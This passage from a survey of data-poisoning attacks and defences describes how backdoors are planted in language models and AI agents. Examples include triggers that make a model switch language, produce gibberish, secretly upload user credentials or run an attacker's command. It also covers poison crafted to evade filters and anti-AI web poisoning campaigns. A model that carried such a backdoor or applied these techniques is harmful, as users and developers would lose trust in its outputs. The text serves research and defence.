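where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 70% success rate takes about 23 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 27 in one of 100,000. They caution that other formulas would fit the same data, so it is a poor guide to much larger datasets. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. It passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried.

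### Why more clean text may not help

One likely explanation is that clean text never contains the trigger. The backdoor therefore doesn't change the model's predictions on clean documents, so their gradients don't counteract it. An attacker who wants general damage has to make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the gradients from every clean document counteract that.

Suppose a model has two separate weights, both starting at 0. Each training example that uses a weight moves it 2% of the way towards the value that suits that example best. Weight A matters only when the trigger is present, so only poisoned examples move it, and they pull it towards 1. Weight B matters for all text, so poisoned examples pull it towards 1 and clean ones pull it towards 0. The table shows where the weights end up, on average, with 250 poisoned examples spread evenly through training.

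| Clean examples | Weight A (trigger only) | Weight B (all text) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.0025 |
| 10 million | 0.99 | 0.000025 |

The reachability equation, $g_c + \varepsilon g_p = 0$, leads to the same conclusion. A backdoored model predicts clean text about as well as a clean model does, so the clean gradient $g_c$ is close to zero at the backdoored model's weights. The poison gradient $g_p$ has almost nothing to cancel, so a very small ratio ε can be enough.

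One hundred documents may have failed because, as Souly and colleagues suggest, the model needs a certain number of consecutive training steps on poisoned data. As this hypothesis predicts, Pythia needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. The size of each step also matters. When they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate 16-fold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. But the number of steps can't be the full explanation, because Pythia learned the backdoor in about four steps when each contained 1,024 poisoned examples.

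The two ideas are compatible, since one concerns how poisoned documents create the backdoor and the other concerns why clean text doesn't remove it. Neither has been tested decisively. The second could be tested directly by adding clean documents in which normal text follows the trigger. If it is right, the attacker should need more poisoned documents as the number of these clean documents grows.

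Another test would be to plant false beliefs, which have no trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained models to claim, for example, that California is larger than Texas. Clean text does contradict such claims, so the amount of poison needed should grow with the number of true statements on the subject. Zhang and colleagues tried this attack only with 0.1% of the data poisoned and at one dataset size, so the prediction remains untested.

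Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation using a single-neuron classifier. They calculate how strong a trigger must be when only a fraction π of one class carries it. If the neuron's features are fixed, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron adapts its features to the data, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Accuracy on clean data barely changes in either case.

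They found the same advantage for networks that learn features on small image datasets, but did not test language models. Their theory also doesn't predict that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, because a trigger of fixed strength still fails once the poisoned share gets small enough. That may be because clean inputs in their model vary at random in the trigger's direction, so some partly resemble the trigger, whereas clean text contains nothing like a made-up phrase.

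### Clean training can still wear a backdoor down

In the two-weight example, clean data never change weight A. In a real network, no weight is reserved for the trigger. The backdoor shares its weights with everything else the network has learned, so clean training changes them. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, in a way they couldn't explain.

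Fine-tuning had a stronger effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. A fixed number of poisoned examples is therefore most likely to suffice when they are spread throughout training.

Training against the planted behaviour worked faster still, even without the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and 50 to 100 of these examples substantially weakened its tendency to switch to German. Similar training brought the attack's success rate on Pythia close to zero.

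### Later tests

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, describes a test in pre-training runs closer to commercial scale, with trillions of tokens. The developers planted triggers that made the models switch to French or German. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion.

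In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made an AI agent secretly upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. As in the 250-document study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

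They also found that clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor but usually kept it from spreading to ordinary requests, as the explanation above would suggest. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues, in which it varied a hundredfold.

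Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the clearest limit on the 250-document figure in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run an attacker's command when a rare string appeared. The table shows the percentage of test requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced that command after all the post-training. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

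| Model | Pre-training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0 | – | 20.8 |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4 | 0.8 |

With a different trigger, a type of file path, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and results varied widely between seeds in the main experiments. The 20.8% may therefore be partly luck, but 250 documents were clearly not enough.

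Larger models were more vulnerable here too. When every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, the file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, said when it was published that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was harder to learn than one that produces gibberish, and it had to survive post-training. Their experiments don't show which difference raised the number of documents required.

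## Would a developer notice the damage, and would an attacker choose it?

Indiscriminate poison lowers test accuracy, which nearly every developer checks. But a developer who sees a low score still has to work out that poison caused it and find the examples to remove, which is much harder.

### Noticing the loss

TGDA lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy from 99.13% to 98.02%, which raised its errors on the 10,000 test images from 87 to 198. The error counts of two equally good networks, each tested on a separate set of 10,000 images, would typically differ by less than 20 by chance. A developer who had also trained the network on clean data would almost certainly notice an increase of 111.

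A developer training on new data has no clean run to compare with, because anyone who knew which images were clean would train on those. The developer sees only a score of 98.02%, which looks respectable, and has to find something else to compare it with.

A developer who has no clean model for comparison could use the previous model, tested on the same images. Suppose the previous model scored 97.5%, and the new data would have raised accuracy to 99.13% without the poison but raises it only to 98% with it. The developer sees a half-point gain and has no reason to worry.

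As when checking for altered images, the test set has to come from a source the attacker couldn't access. Trusted test sets are often small. On 1,000 images, the two MNIST networks would make about 9 and 20 errors, a difference that could occasionally occur by chance.

A developer with some trusted training data can train one network on that data and another on the full dataset. Extra data normally improves accuracy, so a lack of improvement is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues' network reached 82.30% accuracy when trained on 5,000 clean images. ResNet-18 reached 89.41% with the full dataset and 3% TGDA poison, so the poisoned data would seem to help. With 3% Gradient Canceling poison it reached 81.22%, which would expose the attack. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differed, but it suggests that a small trusted subset reveals only severe damage.

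### Tracing the loss to its source

Accuracy can also be low because of careless labels, a change of camera or a software bug. Retraining without parts of the data can help narrow down the cause.

Suppose one of 16 equally sized data sources contains all the poison, which makes up 3% of the whole dataset. The developer trains one network on eight sources and another on the other eight, then repeats the process on the half that gave the worse network. After four rounds, one source remains. The eight training runs together take less than twice the computation of one full run, because each round halves the data. The poison also becomes easier to see as the search narrows, since it makes up almost half of the bad source.

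Checking each data source for damage fails if the attacker spreads the poison across many sources, and it gives noisy results on small datasets. It also can't distinguish sabotage from poor quality, though the developer may not need to know, since dropping a bad source helps either way.

### Filtering out the poison

Most filters give each training example a suspicion score and remove those with the highest scores. A loss filter removes the examples that the model fits worst. An influence filter removes those with the largest estimated effect on the trained model. Sever, the strongest of the three in these tests, finds the direction in which the examples' training gradients vary most and removes the examples whose gradients lie furthest along it.

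Lu and colleagues tested these filters against TGDA in 2022 and two of them against Gradient Canceling in 2023. The results are accuracy drops on MNIST, in percentage points, at a 3% poison ratio. "Clipped" means pixel values had to stay within the range of the clean images, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Attack and victim | No filter | Loss filter | Influence filter | Sever |
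|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA, logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 |
| TGDA, three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| TGDA, convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Gradient Canceling, logistic regression | 22.79 | – | 21.99 | 12.81 |
| Gradient Canceling, three-layer network | 6.10 | – | 5.59 | 3.22 |
| Gradient Canceling, convolutional network | 9.55 | – | 8.57 | 5.55 |
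| Clipped Gradient Canceling, logistic regression | 11.28 | – | 11.17 | 9.66 |
| Clipped Gradient Canceling, three-layer network | 3.25 | – | 3.16 | 2.26 |
| Clipped Gradient Canceling, convolutional network | 5.87 | – | 5.56 | 4.36 |

The loss and influence filters barely helped the neural networks. TGDA's images keep their correct labels and resemble ordinary digits, so a network probably fits them about as easily as genuine ones.

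Sever removed more than 40% of the damage from unclipped Gradient Canceling. A small amount of poison can cancel the clean gradient only if its own gradients are large and point in similar directions, which is the pattern Sever searches for. When clipping limited how extreme the poison could be, Sever removed only 14% to 30% of the damage. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Sever significantly reduced TGDA's effect, but seven eighths of the damage to the convolutional network remained.

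These tests also gave the developer an advantage, because each filter removed as many examples as the attacker had added, a number a real developer would have to guess. Sever helped less when there was more poison. At a 100% ratio, it reduced unclipped Gradient Canceling's damage to the convolutional network only from 23.80 points to 21.05.

### Poison built to pass the filters

TGDA's poison was not designed to evade filters. Koh and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain by planning for them. They tested five filters on linear models. One removed examples that the model fitted badly, another removed those far from their class's average, and a third removed those far from their nearest neighbours. The other two looked for outliers along particular directions in the data.

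A nearest-neighbour filter treats an example as normal if others lie close to it, so an attacker can evade it by placing many poisoned examples together. Koh and colleagues proved that, against a two-class SVM or logistic regression, copies of just two poisoned examples can produce any model that many different ones can, provided that the filters' limits stay fixed and have a suitable shape. Removing exact duplicates would stop the simplest version of this attack, but an attacker could use near-copies instead.

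To pass the other filters, the attacker treats their limits as constraints while optimizing the poison. The loss filter is the hardest to plan for because its scores depend on the model that the poison produces. The improved min-max attack therefore requires the poison to have a low loss at a chosen set of damaged weights.

The spam and film-review results given earlier came from attacks that had to get past these filters. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed. Stronger regularization, which limits how much any example can change the model, sometimes increased the damage because the model became less able to fit the poisoned examples separately.

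None of the attacks discussed here has been shown to do equally severe damage to a deep network trained from scratch on filtered data. Lu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade Sever by limiting how strongly the poison's gradients align, but this would probably weaken the poison, as clipping does.

### Voting instead of filtering

Filters are usually tested against known attacks, so a new attack may beat them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence (DPA) with a guarantee that holds against any attack that makes no more than a certain number of changes to the training set.

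1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups, using only the example's own content. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values.
2. The developer trains a separate network on each group.
3. The networks vote on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 900 of 1,200 networks call a digit "3" and 200 call it "8", each changed vote can narrow the gap by two. The attacker has to change more than 350 votes, and therefore more than 350 training examples, to alter the answer. (Replacing an image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.)

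The drawback is that each network learns from very little data. With 1,200 groups, each MNIST network sees about 50 images and classifies only 76.97% of test images correctly on average. The vote reaches 95.85%, and at least half of the test images keep their correct answers after any 448 additions to or removals from the training set. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 50 networks reaches 70.16% accuracy, and at least half of the test images keep their correct answers after any 9 such changes. A 3% attack on that dataset would add 1,500 images.

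In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested DPA against Gradient Canceling with a 0.8% poison ratio and 1,200 groups. The table below shows accuracy under attack, in percent, calculated by subtracting their reported accuracy drops from the clean accuracies.

| Model | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, poisoned | DPA, clean | DPA, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 84.10 | 91.33 | 86.65 |
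| Three-layer network | 98.04 | 95.79 | 94.65 | 93.36 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13 | 96.36 | 95.53 | 93.87 |

DPA reduced the accuracy drop from poisoning for all three models, which made it worth using under attack for logistic regression. But both neural networks were more accurate under attack without DPA than with it, because DPA lowered their accuracy by more than the attack did.

DPA guaranteed the convolutional network only 47.22% accuracy here, though the network achieved 93.87%. The guarantee is pessimistic for indiscriminate attacks because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole poison budget against each test image separately. An indiscriminate attacker has to use one set of poison against all of them.

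*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) treats DPA as typical of a family of defences that limit how many votes one example can affect. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the idea by letting each part of the data train more than one network.

If the attacker can change only labels, the guarantee reduces accuracy much less. Levine and Feizi first let the networks learn from all the images without labels, then trained each network using only its own group's labels. On CIFAR-10, this gave 89.02% accuracy, and predictions for at least half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand any 392 flipped labels.

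### Attacks on one group

An attacker who wants to avoid a visible drop in accuracy can aim at fewer inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a middle case, in which the model makes mistakes on a whole group of inputs and works normally on the rest. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article, gives the example of a malware author who wants a detector to pass one family of malicious programs. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact inputs in advance or add a trigger to them.

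Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker a separate dataset of the same kind as the developer's, but not the training data itself. The attacker trained a network on that separate dataset and used the network's features to sort the images into 100 clusters. The attacker then chose one cluster and added images from it to the developer's data under a single wrong label.

On CIFAR-10, adding 126 poisoned images to 25,000 clean training images raised the error rate on one cluster by about 74 percentage points. The network was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on the poisoned data.

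Flipped labels are a very weak indiscriminate attack because the correct label still outnumbers the wrong ones when mistakes are spread over all the data. In that cluster, however, there were about as many false labels as genuine images, so the correct label lost its lead, even though the false labels made up only 0.5% of the whole training set.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that a learner is inherently vulnerable to poisoning if it decides on one label for each group as a whole. Real networks don't fully behave this way, and the paper's attacks didn't reduce any group's accuracy to 0%.

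Larger networks seem to be more vulnerable to these attacks. On face photographs, the attack raised the error rate on the five worst-hit groups by an average of 13.2 points when the developer trained only a network's last layer, and by 38.5 points with all 134 million weights trained. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, found the same trend in 1,626 experiments on images and text. They argue that larger models can memorize more, so their predictions for a small group depend more on that group's own training examples.

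Groups also differ in how hard they are to attack. The interactive article describes attacks on linear SVMs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Making the model misclassify at least half of the low earners who had never married took 1,490 poisoned examples, compared with 281 for divorced craft and repair workers. Its experiments on synthetic data suggest that a group surrounded by similar examples is harder to attack than one at the edge. The size of the group had no clear effect.

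Filters can struggle here too. On the face photographs, a method that clusters examples by the network's internal activity removed all the poison, but also many genuine images, for a total of 25.7% of the training set. The extra error on the attacked group fell only from 22.2 points to 18.8, and the model became less accurate on the rest of the data.

A developer could do better by measuring accuracy separately for each group, using carefully labelled test images. Jagielski and colleagues suggest this but point out that the developer has to know which groups might be attacked. If a test set of 10,000 images is divided into 100 clusters, each cluster has about 100 images. A 74-point rise in error rate would be obvious in any cluster, but a 15-point rise, typical when the attacker chose clusters using a different kind of network from the developer's, could be hard to distinguish from the largest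 difference that arises by chance among the 100 clusters.

### What each attack buys

The next table compares three attacks on CIFAR-10. The experiments used different networks and training sets, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Goal | Poisoned images | Loss in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General damage (TGDA, ResNet-18) | 1,050 added to 35,000 | 5.54 |
| One cluster | 126 added to 25,000 | about 2 |
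| One image | 500 of 50,000 altered | about 0.01 |

The cluster attack is easier to notice than its narrow target suggests. Errors on the cluster itself account for about 0.7 points of lost overall accuracy, but in attacks on the five worst-hit clusters, accuracy on all other images also fell by 1.3 points on average. An attack on film reviews did far less damage outside its target group.

The usual argument for targeted and backdoor attacks is that they last longer because they are harder to notice. A developer who notices general damage can undo it by dropping the suspect data and retraining, or by going back to an older model, but will release a poisoned model if nothing seems wrong. Backdoors can also require very little poisoned data, as in the study where 250 documents were enough. General damage is also a poor way to gain one particular benefit, such as getting one malicious file past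 a detector.

Still, targeted attacks don't always work, as the gradient-matching tests on planes showed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports that success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. The attacker in the gradient-matching tests knew the training data, the architecture and the training recipe, and attacks prepared on a substitute model do much worse. An attacker can pick an easy target unless they need a particular image misread.

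General damage also causes more errors per poisoned example. The TGDA attack in the table caused about one extra error for every two poisoned images, while the targeted attack used 500 images to cause a single error. An attacker who benefits from every mistake may prefer general damage. A spammer, for example, gains whenever spam gets through, or when a filter blocks so much genuine mail that people turn it off.

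Small losses may also go unnoticed for a long time, which might satisfy a competitor who only wants a rival's product to be slightly worse. Going back to an older model doesn't always fully solve the problem either, especially for a spam filter or malware detector that has to keep up with new threats.

Some attackers may want the developer to see the damage. An extortionist needs the victim to believe the threat, and a saboteur may want to discredit a product in public. People who alter their own photographs may hope that a visible failure persuades companies to stop collecting the images.

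There is little evidence about what attackers prefer. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues in which companies regarded poisoning as one of the most worrying attacks on their machine-learning systems, but this doesn't show how often attacks happen or what they aim for. NIST records real attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Those attackers presumably wanted the filter to let through spam in general, so they had a reason to prefer broad errors to one specific error.

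## Can activists or attackers degrade a large language model through web data?

Developers collect much of their training text with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Some activists who oppose AI now feed those crawlers bad text, hoping to make future models worse in general. Nobody appears to have published evidence that this has harmed any released model, and general damage would take far more text than these activists are known to have put online.

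### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which launched publicly in January 2026, asks website owners to pass its output on to AI crawlers. The output is computer code and technical text with deliberate mistakes, newly generated for each request. Its organizers say on their website that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens humanity. In response, they write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a source told the technology news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

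Nobody has published a count of the websites participating in Poison Fountain. The best evidence of the project's size comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 25 Reddit communities and the output of three anti-AI tools. Poison Fountain's forum had 306 threads by mid-June 2026, and its developer had written more than half of the posts with a known author. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5% of the threads, and doubts appeared in 16.3%. The developer released 11 new versions between February and June.

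At least one outsider has built on the service. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, puts links to the poisoned pages on every page of a forum. By default it also includes a request that crawlers avoid those pages, so only crawlers that ignore the request will collect them.

A larger Reddit group, r/poisonai, invents news stories for AI systems to repeat. It had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

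Supporters make a moral case for these campaigns. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) places them in a tradition that includes the Alabama bus boycott and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. Critics doubt that the campaigns work or worry about who gets hurt. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, argues that people who protect their own pictures or manipulate single prompts do not change the overall quality of AI tools, which is what threatens creative workers. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warns that systems used by hospitals and banks may be easier to harm than ChatGPT because they often learn from narrower datasets and get fewer security checks.

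### Training or retrieval?

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary told people that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, a story that members of r/poisonai had been posting. Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that the tool runs on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. That model came out in 2025, so its training data can't have contained the story, and the false summary isn't evidence that anyone poisoned that data.

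The likely cause is retrieval. When a question comes in, an AI search tool looks up web pages and gives them to the model with the question. The model summarizes those pages, and its weights stay the same. DuckDuckGo seems to have corrected the answer since, which doesn't require retraining.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* similarly confuses retrieval with training. It describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about a hot-dog-eating championship that doesn't exist. Leading chatbots repeated the page's claims in less than 24 hours. No developer could collect the page, filter it, train a model on it and release the model that quickly, so the chatbots must have retrieved it. The Israel-funded think tank in Gault's (2026) *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to retrieve.

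Retrieval attacks can mislead many people with very little text, since a false page competes only with the other pages that the search returns. But they aren't evidence about the effects of poisoned training data. One way to tell the two apart is to repeat the question with web search turned off. If the false answer disappears, it came from a page. If it remains, and the model's training data is recent enough to include the false story, poisoned training data is one possible explanation, although models also make things up without being attacked.

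### What crawlers have collected so far

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect in 68% of those, such as a factual error, a call to a function that doesn't exist, or logic that does the opposite of what it should.

They then searched the Common Crawl archive, which supplies many training sets. Its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's own feed. The archive contained nothing from the one independent deployment they could check. Commercial developers don't publish what their own crawlers store, so the true total may be much higher.

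Other tools, called tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set, and found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes. FineWeb's crawls ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so the search couldn't have found any of that tool's output.

The study also ran the output through the public filters that developers used to build three well-known text datasets. The table shows the percentage of documents that passed.

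| Documents | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM-baseline filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes pages, imitating web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |

(Only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English, which lowers the last row.)

The filters removed Poison Fountain text mostly because it looks like technical documentation. Most of the removals came from a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which removed even more of the genuine documentation. None of the filters checks whether a statement is true.

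Code got through more easily. The filters built for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, a code-sharing site. But those filters process files from public code repositories, while Poison Fountain's volunteers send code to web crawlers. The filters would therefore miss the errors if someone uploaded the code to a repository, but the result doesn't measure how much is already there. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so its effect on a model is unknown.

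### From a web comment to a training set

An attacker without a popular website can post comments on other people's sites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, a public training set.

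1. Of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments.
2. When software extracted the main text from those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments remained.
3. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages.

Multiplying the three fractions (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13% of the pages an attacker might try. For pages already known to have comments, it is about 4%.

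Whether a comment gets through the filters depends mostly on the page around it, because the filters accept or reject whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Planted advertisements would not work, because the archive's crawler stores pages before the ads load.

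The 0.13% may be too high in practice because it includes every page with comments, whether or not an attacker could post there. In a larger count, fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted comments without an account. Spam protection on live sites would rule out more pages.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poisoned documents, with about 300 of each. The gibberish attack survived rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, and a trigger for making a model comply with harmful requests survived in 6.7%. Claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase preserves a false claim.

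Text planted in training data can change what a small model prefers. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of tokens favoured one company over a rival. The largest model then favoured that company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After both models had trained further on clean chat data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the bias after this further training than smaller ones did. The experiment measured only the planted preference, so it doesn't show whether the models became worse at anything else.

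### How much text would general damage take?

The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens. Nobody knows what share of poison would seriously harm such a model's general performance. At 1%, for example, an attacker would need 2.6 billion poisoned tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in that study. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, the attacker would have to try more than a billion pages.

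| Poison in a 260-billion-token training set | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | Pages to attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents (enough for the gibberish backdoor) | 420,000 | 250 | 190,000 |
| 0.001% of tokens | 2.6 million | 1,550 | 1.2 million |
| 0.1% of tokens | 260 million | 155,000 | 119 million |
| 1% of tokens | 2.6 billion | 1.55 million | 1.2 billion |

The calculation assumes that every developer's filters work like Dolma 3's, that the developer uses every page that passes them, and that nobody removes the poison as repeated text. It also assumes that each surviving comment is 1,680 tokens long, which greatly favors the attacker, since comments in the survival test averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. At that length, a 1% share requires 52 million surviving comments and about 40 billion attempts, while a monthly Common Crawl archive holds only two or three billion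 pages. Targeting only pages with comments reduces the attempts to about 1.3 billion, which is still many times the number of such pages in one archive.

Website owners can skip the comment stage. Assuming pages of equal length and the survival rates in the filter table, a 1% share would take about 3 million stored pages with C4's filters, 12 million with FineWeb's, and 1.5 billion with DCLM-baseline's. Software can generate that many pages cheaply, so the attack is limited by how many pages crawlers will take and how many site owners join in. Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain documents in half a year.

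Even if poisoned text made up 1% of the training data, it might do little damage. Randomly corrupting that much text barely raised the loss in the scaling-law fit described earlier, although text optimized to do harm could have a larger effect.

### Where a little poison goes further

A campaign is more likely to succeed when it competes with little genuine text. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on standard tests. In the 260-billion-token example, that share is about 1,550 documents. An organized group could realistically produce that many, but the damage stays within one subject.

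Languages with little text online are exposed in the same way. If a language makes up 0.01% of the training set, or 26 million tokens, an attacker could supply 1% of the training text in that language with about 155 documents. Wikipedia, which many training sets include, is also easier to poison in smaller languages. Developers use copies of it made at regular times, and Carlini and colleagues warned that a malicious edit made shortly before a copy could end up in it even if volunteers soon removed the edit. According to lecture slides from Northeastern University, 22 of the non-English editions are easier to attack this way than the English one, partly because the timing of their copies is more predictable.

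Image generators have a comparable weakness. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that a model trained on them learns to connect a word, such as "dog", with the wrong kind of image. Fewer than 100 such pictures can corrupt the results for one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite. So few can be enough because only a tiny part of an image collection shows any one thing. Nightshade is therefore closer to an attack on one cluster of images than to indiscriminate poisoning, though its developers have reported that attacking many concepts at once can spoil a model's output in general.

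People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but how long its effect lasts is less certain. Wilkowski cites tests in which simple processing, such as enlarging the image, weakened Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style.

Poisoning a small model takes fewer documents because it trains on less text. For a model trained on 12 billion tokens, a 1% share is about 71,000 documents, roughly a twentieth of the number for the largest model. For a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 1% is only 100. But developers usually choose or write those examples themselves, so an attacker may not be able to add any by posting text on the web.

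### What developers can do

Removing duplicates stops the simplest attacks, which repeat the same text. One blogger's tarpit served the same small pool of pages under many addresses, and its 179 captures in Common Crawl contained only 55 different documents. Poison Fountain avoids this by generating new text each time. Strict quality filters, such as DCLM-baseline's, also remove poison, but they discard a lot of genuine text with it and don't detect falsehoods.

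Developers can address the problem more directly by choosing their sources. They can favour sites with known editors or exclude sites whose owners announce that they serve poison, since all three places where Zhang and colleagues confirmed tool output in the archive had been disclosed on Reddit. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments, or comparing copies of a page over time and treating newly added comments with suspicion. For code, developers can run the program or check that the functions it calls exist, which would catch some of Poison Fountain's mistakes.

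A developer can also train on pages stored before a campaign began. FineWeb's existing crawls are safe from Poison Fountain because they predate it. Older pages work well for history or mathematics, but a model needs recent pages to know about recent events or new versions of programming tools, and for those the developer has to rely on choosing and checking sources.
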